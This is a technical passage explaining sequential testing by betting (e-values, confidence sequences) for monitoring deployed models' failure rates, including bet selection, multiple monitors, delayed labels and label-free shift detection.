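Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(ε − zₜ)), with λₜ between 0 and 1/(1 − ε).

This wealth grows when answers pass. If the risk is at least ε at every step, the wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so reaching it is evidence that the risk is below ε. A bet against the 10% level, aimed at a true failure rate of 5%, multiplies the wealth by 1.056 for each pass and by 0.5 for each failure. The team could issue a certificate after 56 passes in a row. A model that fails on 5% of answers would need about 180 answers on average.

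The certificate applies to future outputs if the distribution of losses is fixed, but not if it can shift, as Timans and colleagues state explicitly. A model that fails on 5% of its first 1,000 answers and on 30% afterwards will almost certainly earn a certificate. This would not count as a statistical error, because the rejected claim, that the risk was at least 10% at every step, was false.

Organisations may still want continuous assurance for a model that keeps changing. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study a language model that runs inside one regulated organisation under an error budget and learns while in use. They argue that existing methods cannot provide a safety certificate that is valid at every moment in this setting.

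### How evaluators lose the guarantee

An evaluator who sees a loss before betting on it can make any model look bad. Choosing between bets after seeing the results has the same effect and is harder to notice. Polson and colleagues describe two gamblers who bet on a fair coin, one staking everything on heads and the other everything on tails. After one toss, the larger of the two fortunes is certain to be double the starting amount, although neither gambler could expect a profit.

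Trying many betting fractions on a recorded stream and reporting the best repeats this mistake on a larger scale. In the earlier stream, six of the fifteen answers failed, so the best fraction in hindsight is the one aimed at 40%. It would have produced a wealth of 107 instead of 22. In large samples, the best wealth in hindsight reaches 20 whenever the number of failures is about 2.45 standard deviations above its expected value. Checking for a best wealth of 20 is therefore an ordinary significance test with a fixed threshold, and a team that repeats it indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. Tuning on separate data is harmless, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues require separate data for setting their stakes. A monitor can also tune its bets on its own stream, as long as each result affects only later bets.

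An estimated likelihood ratio can also break the guarantee if its denominator doesn't match the null hypothesis. The numerator only determines the bet, so the evaluator can estimate it freely from past losses. Suppose a team wants an alarm if a model gets worse, and it estimates the model's old failure rate at 8% when it was really 10%. A likelihood ratio with 8% in the denominator and 16% in the numerator raises a false alarm on the unchanged model with a probability of 22% to 29%. If the numerator is instead learned from the losses, a false alarm is eventually certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this by replacing the estimate of the old failure rate with an upper confidence limit. They typically give half of the permitted error to that limit and half to the monitoring.

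Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues point out that averaging the denominator over several acceptable rates is also unsafe. The average of the likelihoods for rates of 2% and 10% can be as small as half the likelihood for 10%. The evidence against a model with a 10% rate can then be twice as large as it should be, and the limit on its false alarms rises from 5% to 10%. Sometimes there is no credible likelihood to use, a difficulty Cho and Sun (2026) describe in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* for systems in which a language model generates and revises an output until it is good enough to release.

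Even when the calculation is correct, the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the cases that reach the monitor and the scores they receive. If a model fails on 6% of answers, but complaints make failed answers three times as likely as good ones to be reviewed, the failure rate among reviewed answers is 16%. If all answers are reviewed, but the judge rejects 5% of good answers as well as every failed one, the measured failure rate is 10.7%, which is above the team's limit. If the judge instead misses 40% of failures and rejects no good answers, a true failure rate of 15% is measured as 9%, and the monitor will probably not raise an alarm.

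Late labels can distort the sample in the same way. Lindon and Kallus (2026) observe in *Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay* that a treatment in an online experiment can affect both the value of an outcome and when it arrives, and that these effects can go in opposite directions. If customers complain within an hour, but an answer counts as a pass only after a week without complaints, nearly all the first labels will be failures.

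If a team repairs a model after an alarm and restarts the test with a wealth of 1, the repaired version gets its own 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm. Restarting without an alarm is more dangerous because it can happen far more often. A team that restarts every week runs 52 tests a year, and its probability of at least one false alarm in that year can reach 93%. Changing the betting strategy keeps the guarantee intact if the team carries over its current wealth, which Polson and colleagues prove even when the timing of the change depends on the data.

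Using a sliding window can amount to restarting the monitor. Timans and colleagues use windows of recent losses to make their monitor react faster, and warn that short windows increase the chance of false alarms. The guarantee still holds if the window is used only to choose λ. If old losses also drop out of the wealth, the monitor restarts constantly, and the evaluator can then limit only how often false alarms occur over time.

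### Many monitors at once

A team that monitors 20 types of failure, each with a 5% false-alarm limit, can face a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the monitors are independent. To limit that chance to α across m tests, the team can raise each test's threshold from 1/α to m/α, in this case from 20 to 400. Each test then has a false-alarm probability of at most α/m, and these probabilities add up to at most α, however the tests depend on one another. The higher threshold delays detection only moderately because wealth grows exponentially. When the true failure rate is 20%, the bet in the running example needs about 67 answers on average to reach 20 and about 135 to reach 400.

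Timans and colleagues run a separate betting test for each candidate setting of a model's decision threshold. Their false-alarm guarantee holds over time for each setting individually, but not for all settings together. An evaluator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best therefore has no guarantee without a correction for testing multiple settings.

If the team only needs to know whether anything is wrong, it can average the monitors' wealth and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. The guarantee still holds because averaging e-values cannot raise the expected value above 1, so the average is also an e-value. With 20 monitors, this alarm comes no later than when one of them reaches 400, and it can come earlier if several have moderate wealth. The average does not show which monitor is responsible.

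Gao, Zhang and colleagues use direct e-Holm, which does identify individual violations. It averages a monitor's wealth with all the wealths still below 1/α, and rejects that monitor's null hypothesis if the average is at least 1/α. If three monitors have wealths of 50, 12 and 0.5, the average for the first is 20.8. This is above the threshold of 20 for the 5% level, so the team can reject the first null hypothesis. The simple correction would have required a wealth of 60.

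*Deadline-Valid Replay*, by Rui Gao (2026), shows how hard these thresholds are to reach in a small evaluation. Gao compared four policies for using Qwen2.5 language models, such as answering at once, sampling several answers or abstaining when uncertain. An answer counted only if it was correct and arrived before a deadline. Gao replayed recorded outputs from four benchmarks under three deadlines and bet on the difference between two policies, prompt by prompt. The leading policy varied with the task and the deadline, but the largest final e-value was 3.675, far below the threshold of 20 for a single test. Correcting for all 72 comparisons (six pairs of policies on four benchmarks under three deadlines) raised the threshold to 72/0.05 = 1,440.

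The value of 3.675 came from 120 prompts, but the two policies had different results on only three of them. A fair bet on which policy wins such a prompt can at most double the wealth, so three prompts could have produced at most 8. Reaching 20 takes at least five such prompts, all won by the same policy, and reaching 1,440 takes at least eleven. The low e-value is therefore not evidence that the two policies perform equally well.

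## How should the monitor choose its bets?

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any predictable betting fractions, so the evaluator can choose them solely to detect violations quickly. Evaluators usually try to make the expected logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible when the model violates its limit. John Kelly proposed this rule in 1956 for gamblers who know the true odds, and statisticians now call it growth-rate optimality.

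### Why the logarithm of wealth?

Maximising expected wealth would ruin the bettor. Suppose the team tolerates a failure rate of 10% and the true rate is 20%. Each answer then multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.1λ, where λ is the bet size. This is largest at λ = 10, where the bettor stakes everything on every answer and expected wealth doubles each time. But a failure multiplies actual wealth by 10, and a pass reduces it to zero permanently. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20, it sounds only if the first two answers both fail, which has a probability of 4%. Expected wealth grows because a few streams become enormously wealthy, but wealth above 20 does not improve the chance of an alarm.

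Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum. If the losses are independent and come from one distribution, the law of large numbers applies to that sum, and ln Wₜ is close to t × g(λ), where

g(λ) = E[ln(1 + λ(z − ε))]

is the growth rate. For pass/fail losses with a true failure rate p,

g(λ) = p ln(1 + λ(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λε).

The growth rate is largest at λ = (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)), the formula used earlier for a bet aimed at p. At a true rate of 20%, the best fraction is 1.111, which gives a growth rate of 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889 = 0.0444.

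Betting too much does more harm than betting too little. The growth rate is 0.0354 at half the best fraction but 0.0187 at twice the best fraction. Above a fraction of about 2.6, the growth rate is negative, so wealth tends to shrink even though the model fails twice as often as the team allows.

### How long an alarm takes

The alarm sounds when ln Wₜ reaches ln(1/α). If wealth grows at a rate g, this takes about

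t ≈ ln(1/α) / g

observations. In the running example, ln 20 = 3.00 and g = 0.0444, which gives the 67 answers mentioned earlier. Because wealth overshoots the threshold, the exact average lies between 67 and 83. Individual streams vary widely around this average, with a standard deviation of roughly 60 answers.

If the true rate is 10%, the same bet has a growth rate of −0.0367, and wealth typically falls to about 0.03 after 100 answers. At 15% the growth rate is positive but only 0.0039, so the alarm takes about 780 answers. A bet aimed at 15% would have a growth rate of 0.0122 and raise the alarm after about 245 answers, more than 500 sooner.

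No other valid test can reject much sooner, on average, than a correctly aimed bet. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower bound for valid tests on independent data that are certain to reject eventually when the null hypothesis is false. The average time to rejection is at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the closest distribution in the null hypothesis. For pass/fail data this divergence is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), which equals the growth rate of the correctly aimed bet. At a true rate of 20%, the bound is therefore the same 67 answers.

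### Estimating the best bet from past losses

The team rarely knows the true failure rate in advance. It can instead bet, before each answer, the fraction that would have earned the most on all the answers so far. That fraction solves

Σ (zᵢ − ε) / (1 + λ(zᵢ − ε)) = 0,

where the sum runs over past losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this strategy GRAPA, for "growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative". With pass/fail marks, the solution is simply the bet aimed at the failure rate observed so far. With partial losses, a computer has to search for the solution at every step.

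A closed formula avoids the search. Replacing 1/(1 + y) by 1 − y, which is accurate when y is small, gives the plug-in bet

λₜ = (μ̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the losses before output t. The bet is larger when the average loss is far above ε and when the losses vary little. If the formula gives a negative number, the evaluator bets nothing and the wealth stands still. An upper limit is also necessary, since a few failures at the start could otherwise lead the evaluator to stake nearly everything. Timans and colleagues set the limit at 1/(2ε), half of the largest fraction the rules allow, and let the monitor collect about 100 observations before it starts testing.

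The approximation is poor for the rare, total failures of the running example. It assumes that λ(z − ε) is small, but at the best fraction this term equals 1 for a failure. Once the estimates settle at the true failure rate of 20%, the formula gives 0.1/(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.59, about half of the best fraction. The alarm would then take about 82 answers instead of 67, not counting the extra answers needed to estimate the failure rate. A team with pass/fail marks can avoid this delay by using the exact solution, which is just as easy to compute. For bounded losses in general, *M-estimation with e-statistics* (2026) reports that the search and the closed formula perform equally well in practice.

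### Adjusting the bet after each loss

The online Newton step adjusts the current fraction instead of estimating the best one afresh. With y = zₜ − ε, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the slope s = y/(1 + λₜy), which shows how a slightly larger bet would have changed the logarithm of wealth.
2. Add s² to a running total A, which starts at 1.
3. Set λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + 2.22 × s/A, and cut it back to the permitted range if necessary.

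(The constant 2.22 is 2/(2 − ln 3). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas print the algorithm for wealth factors of the form 1 − λy, so their signs are reversed.)

An evaluator who starts at λ = 0 on the fifteen answers from the earlier table still bets nothing after the first answer, which passes. The second answer fails and raises λ to 1.10, and the third passes and lowers it to 0.96. The adjustments shrink as A grows.

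This method comes with a guarantee about its regret, the amount by which its log-wealth falls short of that of a fixed bet:

ln Wₜ = ln Wₜ(u) − Regretₜ(u),

where Wₜ(u) is the wealth from always betting the fraction u. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) uses this identity to analyse learned bets. If some fixed bet gains at a steady rate and the regret grows more slowly than the number of observations, wealth must eventually reach any threshold. The regret of the online Newton step grows only like the logarithm of that number, as *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) proves.

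The guarantee has two weaknesses for a monitor. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) points out that the guarantee compares the method only with bets that never change. If a model fails mainly on one type of question, a bettor who raises the stake for that type could earn far more than any fixed bet. The usual analysis also limits λ to at most 1/2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Under that limit, even the best bet in the running example would need about 90 answers. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allow larger values.

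In *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) bet on whether a classifier can tell two samples apart. They prove that when the bets use the best available classifier's yes-or-no answers, the method's long-run growth rate within the narrower range is at least 3/16 of what the best fixed fraction could achieve.

### Spreading the money over several bets

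An evaluator can also divide the starting wealth among several fixed fractions, let each share grow or shrink separately, and add up the results:

Wₜ = (Wₜ(λ¹) + … + Wₜ(λᴳ)) / G

Like the average of several monitors' wealth, this total keeps the false-alarm guarantee. It is always at least 1/G of the wealth from the best fraction in the set, so the regret can't exceed ln G, however long the stream runs. If the team splits its money equally among bets aimed at 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%, the regret is at most ln 4 = 1.39, or about 31 answers' growth at a rate of 0.0444 per answer.

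*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) offers both the plug-in bet and a fixed mixture for monitoring systems built on language models, and notes that the mixture needs no estimates from the stream. However, a fixed mixture can miss a violation if none of its bets can profit from it. The four bets above might never detect a model that fails on 10.5% of answers, because even the one aimed at 12% loses money when the true rate is below about 11%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest slowly adding new fractions as the stream grows.

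A mixture can also cover every possible fraction. For pass/fail data, spreading the money evenly over all failure rates from 0% to 100% gives exactly the same wealth as betting on the estimate (failures + 1)/(answers + 2), the strategy used earlier for the confidence sequence. Learning a bet and mixing bets are then the same thing. (In a test of whether the risk is too high, the two agree only while the estimate stays above ε, since the evaluator may not bet on passes.)

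### What learning costs

On the fifteen answers from the earlier table, this estimating bettor ends with a wealth of 32, compared with 22 for the bet aimed at 20%. It would have raised the alarm at the eighth answer instead of the fifteenth, because 40% of the answers failed and it soon aimed above 20%.

The order of the strategies reverses when the violation is milder. The table shows roughly how many answers each strategy needs to reach a wealth of 20 if the observed share of failures matches the true rate throughout.

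| Strategy | True rate 15% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet aimed at the true rate | 245 | 67 | 19 |
| Bet aimed at 15% | 245 | 85 | 37 |
| Bet aimed at 20% | 780 | 67 | 24 |
| Equal split over 12%, 15%, 20% and 30% | 335 | 87 | 25 |
| Estimate from past answers | 510 | 120 | 30 |

The four-way split needs at most about 40% more answers than the correctly aimed bet. The estimating bettor needs up to about twice as many, because it also reserves money for failure rates such as 80%, which a team may have good reason to rule out. A team that knows roughly which violations matter should use that knowledge to choose its bets.

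Part of the extra delay is unavoidable when violations can be arbitrarily small. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the online Newton step to test whether a model gives two groups the same average prediction. If the averages differ by Δ, the expected time to rejection is at most a constant times (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)). In the worst case, this exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of at most about ln(1/Δ²). Agrawal and colleagues show that, at a fixed α, there is a sequence of ever smaller violations for which every valid test that is certain to reject eventually has an average sample size of order (1/D) × ln ln(1/D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the null hypothesis. The double logarithm is the unavoidable part, but it grows so slowly that it matters little for the violations most teams care about.

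Choosing the bets usually takes little computation. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas timed how long a laptop took to compute a confidence sequence for 1,000 pass/fail observations, with 1,000 candidate values for the mean. The plug-in formula took 0.35 seconds, a grid mixture 1.4 seconds, the online Newton step 12 seconds and direct maximisation of log-wealth 197 seconds. A monitor for a single tolerated level tests only one of those 1,000 candidate values, so even the slowest method would take around 0.2 seconds. Long streams are harder because the work per observation can grow with the number of past observations. According to *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022), this is true of both GRAPA and the mixture over all fractions, although for pass/fail data the mixture needs only constant work per step.

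### Betting against a deadline

Growth-rate optimality is a long-run criterion, but a team may need an answer sooner. If a product launches after 100 more reviews, an alarm at the 150th comes too late to inform the launch. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, assign a reward to each possible alarm time and seek the bets with the highest expected reward under a specified violation. They prove that basing each bet only on the time and the current wealth does not reduce the highest expected reward the evaluator can achieve.

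With a hard deadline, every alarm up to observation T earns the same reward and later alarms earn nothing. When the null hypothesis and the violation are each a single distribution, the best strategy has the same power as the best fixed-sample test with T observations. In the running example with T = 100, the team can in effect buy a ticket that pays 25 if at least 16 answers fail. This is the all-or-nothing bet described earlier, with the payoff raised from 20 to 25 so that a price of 1 is fair. The team's wealth is always the ticket's current fair price. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20, which happens once the probability of at least 16 failures, calculated at the 10% rate, reaches 80%. This can happen before observation 100, but if fewer than 16 answers fail, the wealth ends at zero. For normally distributed data, the best strategy never raises an alarm before the deadline.

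A softer way to favor early alarms is to let the reward decay as e^(−t/T), so that an alarm loses 63% of its value with every T observations of delay. Clerico and colleagues derive a constant bet for this reward that is nearly optimal and more aggressive than the growth-optimal bet. For a true failure rate of 20%, their formula gives a bet aimed at 23% if T is 100, at 26% if T is 50 and at 35% if T is 20. The last bet often brings the wealth to the alarm threshold of 20 quickly, but its growth rate is negative, and it has a 15% to 20% chance of never raising the alarm. Their bet is certain to detect the violation eventually only if T is at least 1 divided by the best growth rate, here about 23 observations.

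They also describe a way to improve any pass/fail bet when wealth is close to the threshold. After the twelfth answer in the earlier table, the wealth was 14.03, and a failure would have raised it to 28. Since the threshold is 20, the team could have lowered λ from 1.11 to 0.47. A failure would still have triggered the alarm, while the pass that actually followed would have left 13.4 instead of 12.5. This change never delays the alarm and sometimes triggers it earlier.

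A team that runs out of money or time before the alarm may still be able to reject the null hypothesis with a randomized final step, described both by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Chugg and colleagues. The team draws a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if its wealth is at least U/α. With a final wealth of 8 and α at 5%, the probability of rejection is 40%. The total false-alarm probability stays at or below α, provided the team draws only once and does not resume the test.

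## How is the error rate of a deployed model tracked, with and without labels?

Some teams have no fixed limit, such as a 10% failure rate, but want an alarm if their model does clearly worse in use than it did on test data before release. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor for this in 2022. Later monitors cover models with adjustable decision thresholds and models whose true errors nobody can observe in time.

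### Harmful and benign shifts

The data a deployed model receives nearly always differ from its test data. Podkopaev and Ramdas call such a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerated amount, and benign otherwise. Even a large shift can be benign. In one of their examples, two classes hardly overlap, and the best classifier for a mixture with 70% of one class has an error rate of 2.1%. If that share falls to 30%, the error rate rises to 3.0%. If the centres of the classes are only half as far apart, a similar shift raises the error rate much more. A classifier tuned to a 25% share of one class then has an error rate of 12.7%, which rises to 26% if the share increases to 75%.

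Their monitor compares two confidence bounds:

1. Before release, the team uses labelled test data to compute an upper bound U on the model's risk.
2. In use, the team updates a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk since release whenever new labels arrive. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, so it holds at all times at once.
3. The alarm sounds as soon as Lₜ > U + d, where d is the tolerated increase.

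Suppose both bounds are correct and the shift is benign. Then Lₜ is at most the average risk in use, which is at most the risk before release plus d, and that sum is at most U + d. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If each bound is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the false-alarm probability is at most 5%. To limit the relative increase instead, the team replaces U + d with (1 + d)U.

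Using the upper bound U can make the monitor miss a harmful shift. In their simulation with overlapping classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated a risk increase of 5 percentage points and used 1,000 labelled cases from before release, which put U about 2.5 points above the observed risk. The shift counts as harmful once the risk passes 17.7%, but the monitor raises an alarm only when its lower bound on the risk exceeds roughly 20%. If the risk settled at 19%, the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, however many labels arrived later. Only a larger test set before release can narrow this gap.

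For each of 20 class mixtures, the monitor ran 250 times on 2,000 new cases, which arrived in batches of 50. Betting-based confidence bounds gave the most powerful test and needed the fewest cases. Another experiment used an image classifier for handwritten digits and allowed its error rate to rise by 10 points. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. For a model that labels photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered the alarm.

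As an alternative, Podkopaev and Ramdas tried testing whether the data had changed at all. They used conformal test martingales, which bet that recent cases look unusual compared with earlier ones. The wealth behaved much the same under a slow benign drift and a slow harmful one. If a harmful shift was already complete when monitoring began, the wealth did not grow, because every case came from the same new distribution. Such a test can't replace comparing the model's current risk with its risk before release.

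### One test for every decision threshold

Many models output a score, and a decision threshold ψ turns the score into an action, such as flagging an image as an outlier. A shift can make one threshold unacceptable while another still works. Timans and colleagues therefore play a separate betting game for each candidate threshold. All the games use the same stream, but the losses differ because each threshold would have led to different decisions. If Wₜ(ψ) is the wealth in the game against threshold ψ, the team keeps the set

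Cₜ = {ψ : Wₜ(ψ) < 1/α}.

Many thresholds can be acceptable at once, or none, whereas only one of the candidate values in a confidence sequence is true. If the set of acceptable thresholds becomes empty, changing the threshold no longer helps and the model itself needs an update.

The false-alarm lemma applies Ville's inequality to each threshold separately, which limits the probability of ever rejecting an acceptable threshold to α. This limit covers the first time the wealth reaches 1/α, so a team can permanently remove a threshold at that moment without raising the limit, and the set of remaining thresholds can only shrink.

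Timans and colleagues also describe the lemma as guaranteeing that the set probably contains every currently acceptable threshold. This is more than the lemma proves, because a threshold may have violated the limit earlier but meet it now. For instance, a threshold of 0 flags every image, which works badly while outliers are rare but perfectly if all images are outliers. The monitor will have discarded that threshold by then.

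They tested the method in three settings, with a tolerated risk of 10%, an α of 10% and 50 trials each:

- **Outliers.** An image classifier had to flag photographs of house numbers among pictures of ordinary objects. Both missed outliers and wrongly flagged objects counted as failures. The share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps.
- **Satellite images.** A model trained on images from 2002 to 2012 listed possible land uses for images from 2013 to 2017. It failed if the correct use was not on the list.
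- **Ship engine.** A model trained on a healthy gas turbine predicted an interval for the wear of its compressor, which worsened over about 12,000 recordings. It failed if the true value lay outside the interval.

The simplest alternative, the running average, raises an alarm when the average loss so far exceeds 10%. The table gives the average delay in steps, with one observation per step. "Unreliable thresholds" are those at which the running average raised false alarms in more than 10% of trials.

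| Setting | Losses used | Delay, running average | Unreliable thresholds, running average | Delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Outliers | last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | all | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite images | last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 |
| Ship engine | all | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Ship engine | last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms at any threshold. Its rate was probably so far below the limit because most thresholds had a risk well under 10% before the violation, and the bettor stakes little or nothing when the risk is that low. Chance may partly explain the small percentages for the running average, but it cannot explain the 71%. With 50 trials, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 10% shows a higher rate about 38% of the time.

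The running average is also slower than its mean delay suggests, because alarms before the violation count as negative delays. On an outlier stream with no shift, the average over the last 50 losses had a mean delay of −102 steps. When almost all images suddenly became outliers, betting was slightly faster, with a delay of 91 steps compared with 104 for the running average. Both methods waited for about 100 observations before testing, which probably accounts for most of the delay.

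Timans and colleagues also tried adding the gains from each bet instead of multiplying them. The summed version took 694 steps in the outlier setting using all losses. Its error bound holds only at one time fixed in advance, so it does not justify continuous monitoring.

A threshold can have low risk and still be useless. In the satellite setting, a threshold of 0 lists all 62 land uses every time. The list always includes the correct one, so the threshold can stay in the set forever, but the list gives the user no information. A team should also check how useful the decisions are at the remaining thresholds.

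### Which practical adjustments keep the guarantee?

The evaluator can wait for 100 observations before testing without making false alarms more likely. If the evaluator bets nothing in that period, the wealth stays at 1. If the evaluator bets but ignores any alarm, false alarms can only become rarer. The evaluator may also use these observations to choose the first bet. However, a model that is already failing on the first day goes undetected until the waiting period ends.

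A sliding window keeps the guarantee as long as it affects only the size of the bets. It helps most when a long good period precedes the violation, because old losses would otherwise keep the estimated risk low and the bets small. In the ship-engine setting, a window of 200 cut the average delay from 1,416 steps to 419. Very short windows make the bets erratic. In the outlier setting, the delay was 355 steps with a window of 200, 349 with 50 and 394 with 10.

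Timans and colleagues also let several outputs arrive at each step and average their wealth factors, which amounts to a single bet on the average loss of the batch:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(average loss of batch t − ε)).

The outputs in a batch may depend on one another, as long as their average expected loss, given the earlier batches, is at most ε. In the outlier setting, batches of 50 reduced the delay from 563 steps to 414, but each step then required 50 labels.

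Placing one bet on each batch's average error can waste evidence if the outputs are independent. When a model fails on 20% of outputs and the limit is 10%, one bet on a batch of 50 adds at most ln 2 = 0.69 to the log-wealth on average, even with the largest allowed stake. Fifty separate bets, with stakes chosen for a 20% failure rate, add about 2.2. Averaging is mainly useful when outputs in the same batch are dependent.

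### When labels arrive late

All these monitors require a label for each output that marks it as a failure or a pass. Reviewers may take days to label an output, and a lender may learn only after months whether a borrower repays. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor can process labels in delayed batches, but the team running it must make sure that failures do not enter the test sooner than passes.

A fixed waiting period keeps differences in label delay from distorting the sample. If every label is known within a week, the team can enter each answer into the test exactly one week after it appeared, even if a customer complained within the hour. The bet on that answer may use only labels that the test has already processed. Every alarm then comes a week later than it would with immediate labels.

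If labels are expensive, the team can have reviewers mark a random sample. With one answer in ten reviewed, the running example's average of 67 labels corresponds to about 670 answers. The team must draw the sample without regard to how the answers turned out. (It can also favour informative cases, if it corrects for their higher chance of selection.)

### Monitoring predicted errors

When labels come too late to be useful, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input alone. This can be easier than the original task. If the first model performs badly only on certain groups of cases, the second model needs only to recognise those groups.

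Amoukou and colleagues use the second model only to flag cases whose error is probably high. This relies less on the second model than putting its predicted errors into the monitor in place of the true ones. The alarm would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions, which may become worse in use just as the first model's do. On labelled data, they search for one cutoff that defines a high true error and another that defines a high predicted error. Among the pairs for which less than 20% of the flags are wrong, they choose the pair that catches the largest share of the high errors.

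The monitor then follows the share of flagged cases. Every flag is either right or wrong, so

share with high error ≥ share flagged − share wrongly flagged.

Once the model is in use, the team can observe what share of cases the second model flags, but not what share it flags wrongly. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the share of all cases wrongly flagged is, on average, no higher in use than it was in the labelled data. Suppose that before release 20% of cases had high errors, and the second model flagged 18% of all cases, 15% correctly and 3% wrongly. If it flags 30% in use, the assumption implies that at least 27% of cases now have high errors. In practice, the monitor uses confidence bounds instead of exact shares. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the share of high-error cases in use exceeds the upper bound on that share before release.

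They recommend comparing the 27% with the 15% of cases that were correctly flagged before release, which is more sensitive than comparing it with the 20% that had high errors. The false-alarm guarantee is then narrower, because it covers only high errors that the second model flags. If high errors stay at 20% but the second model starts to catch all of them, correct flags rise from 15% to 20%, and the alarm can sound even though the first model has not become worse.

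The method's main weakness is its assumption about wrong flags, which held for only about half of the shifts in the experiments. When it failed, the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues consider this too small to matter in practice, but on a long stream even a small excess can eventually cause a false alarm if the tolerated increase is zero, as it was in their tests. A team can guard against this by tolerating an increase of a percentage point or more. Larger failures remain possible. For example, if a bank starts to receive unusual applications that look difficult but that its model handles well, wrong flags could rise from 3% to 15%, and the monitor would falsely report a harmful shift.

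The alarm can also miss a real rise in the error rate. It depends only on the inputs, so it cannot respond if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. For example, an economic crisis might make borrowers default more often while their applications look the same as before. The second model would flag the same share of cases, and the probability of an alarm would not change. No monitor that sees only inputs can avoid this, so a team should still collect some labels.

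How well the method works depends on the data. The second models predicted the size of an error poorly, typically explaining less than 30% of its variance. Even so, across 7,273 simulated shifts in four datasets, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, the flag-based monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When predicted errors replaced true ones, the figures were 67% and 41%. The comparison is not quite even because a shift counted as harmful for a method if that method would have raised an alarm with true labels. This gave 2,971 harmful shifts for the flags and 1,218 for the predicted errors.

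One experiment used natural shifts in US census data. Models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 were tested on data from other states and from the years up to 2018. The flag-based monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A monitor based on predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts. Any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, so a monitor could miss many of these shifts without much harm.

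Amoukou and colleagues also compared their flag-based monitor with Detectron, a batch method that trains a new model to agree with the original on its training data and disagree with it on new data. If the new model succeeds, Detectron reports a harmful shift. On data from a US health survey, the first 1,300 new cases contained no shift, but Detectron raised an alarm on 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000 cases. With 2,000 cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts and the flag-based monitor detected 40%, but 61% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 2% of the monitor's. With 8,593 cases, the monitor detected 74% of harmful shifts. Because the two methods measure different things, these results do not show whether sequential testing is better than batch testing.

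### Betting on features

A model can have an acceptable failure rate overall and still fail in predictable circumstances. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for quantile forecasts. For example, a shop might want a forecast of the stock level that covers demand on 90% of days. The forecast is well calibrated if demand exceeds it on 10% of days, and the shop learns every evening whether demand exceeded the forecast.

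Suppose a third of all days have a promotion. Demand exceeds the forecast on 20% of promotion days and 5% of other days, so the overall rate is exactly 10%. If promotions occur at random, an auditor who knows only the past results faces fair bets and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. An auditor who knows about the promotions can bet that demand will exceed the forecast more than 10% of the time on promotion days and less than 10% of the time on other days. With the best stakes, this auditor reaches a wealth of 20 after about 115 days on average.

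Antonov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If forecasts are calibrated given what the auditor knows, no betting strategy based on that knowledge has a positive expected growth rate, even if the forecasts are badly miscalibrated given a fact the auditor lacks. The test remains valid but cannot detect this miscalibration, so the choice of features also determines which null hypothesis is tested.

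The auditor does not need to know in advance which features matter. Before each outcome, the betting fraction is a weighted sum of the features:

λₜ = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

An online learning method like those used for single bets adjusts the weights θ after each outcome. Large weights indicate the circumstances in which the forecasts go wrong. Antonov and colleagues prove that if some fixed set of weights gives a steady enough advantage, the expected time to an alarm is finite, even when the observations depend on one another.

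They used this method to audit Chronos-2, a general forecasting model with 120 million parameters, on daily sales from 1,115 Rossmann stores. For forecasts near the middle of the range, auditors who used no features rarely rejected calibration, but auditors who bet on promotions or Saturdays rejected it in many more stores. Chronos-2 had received both features as inputs, so missing information did not cause the errors. In a separate simulation with correct forecasts, the false alarm rate stayed close to the nominal 5%.

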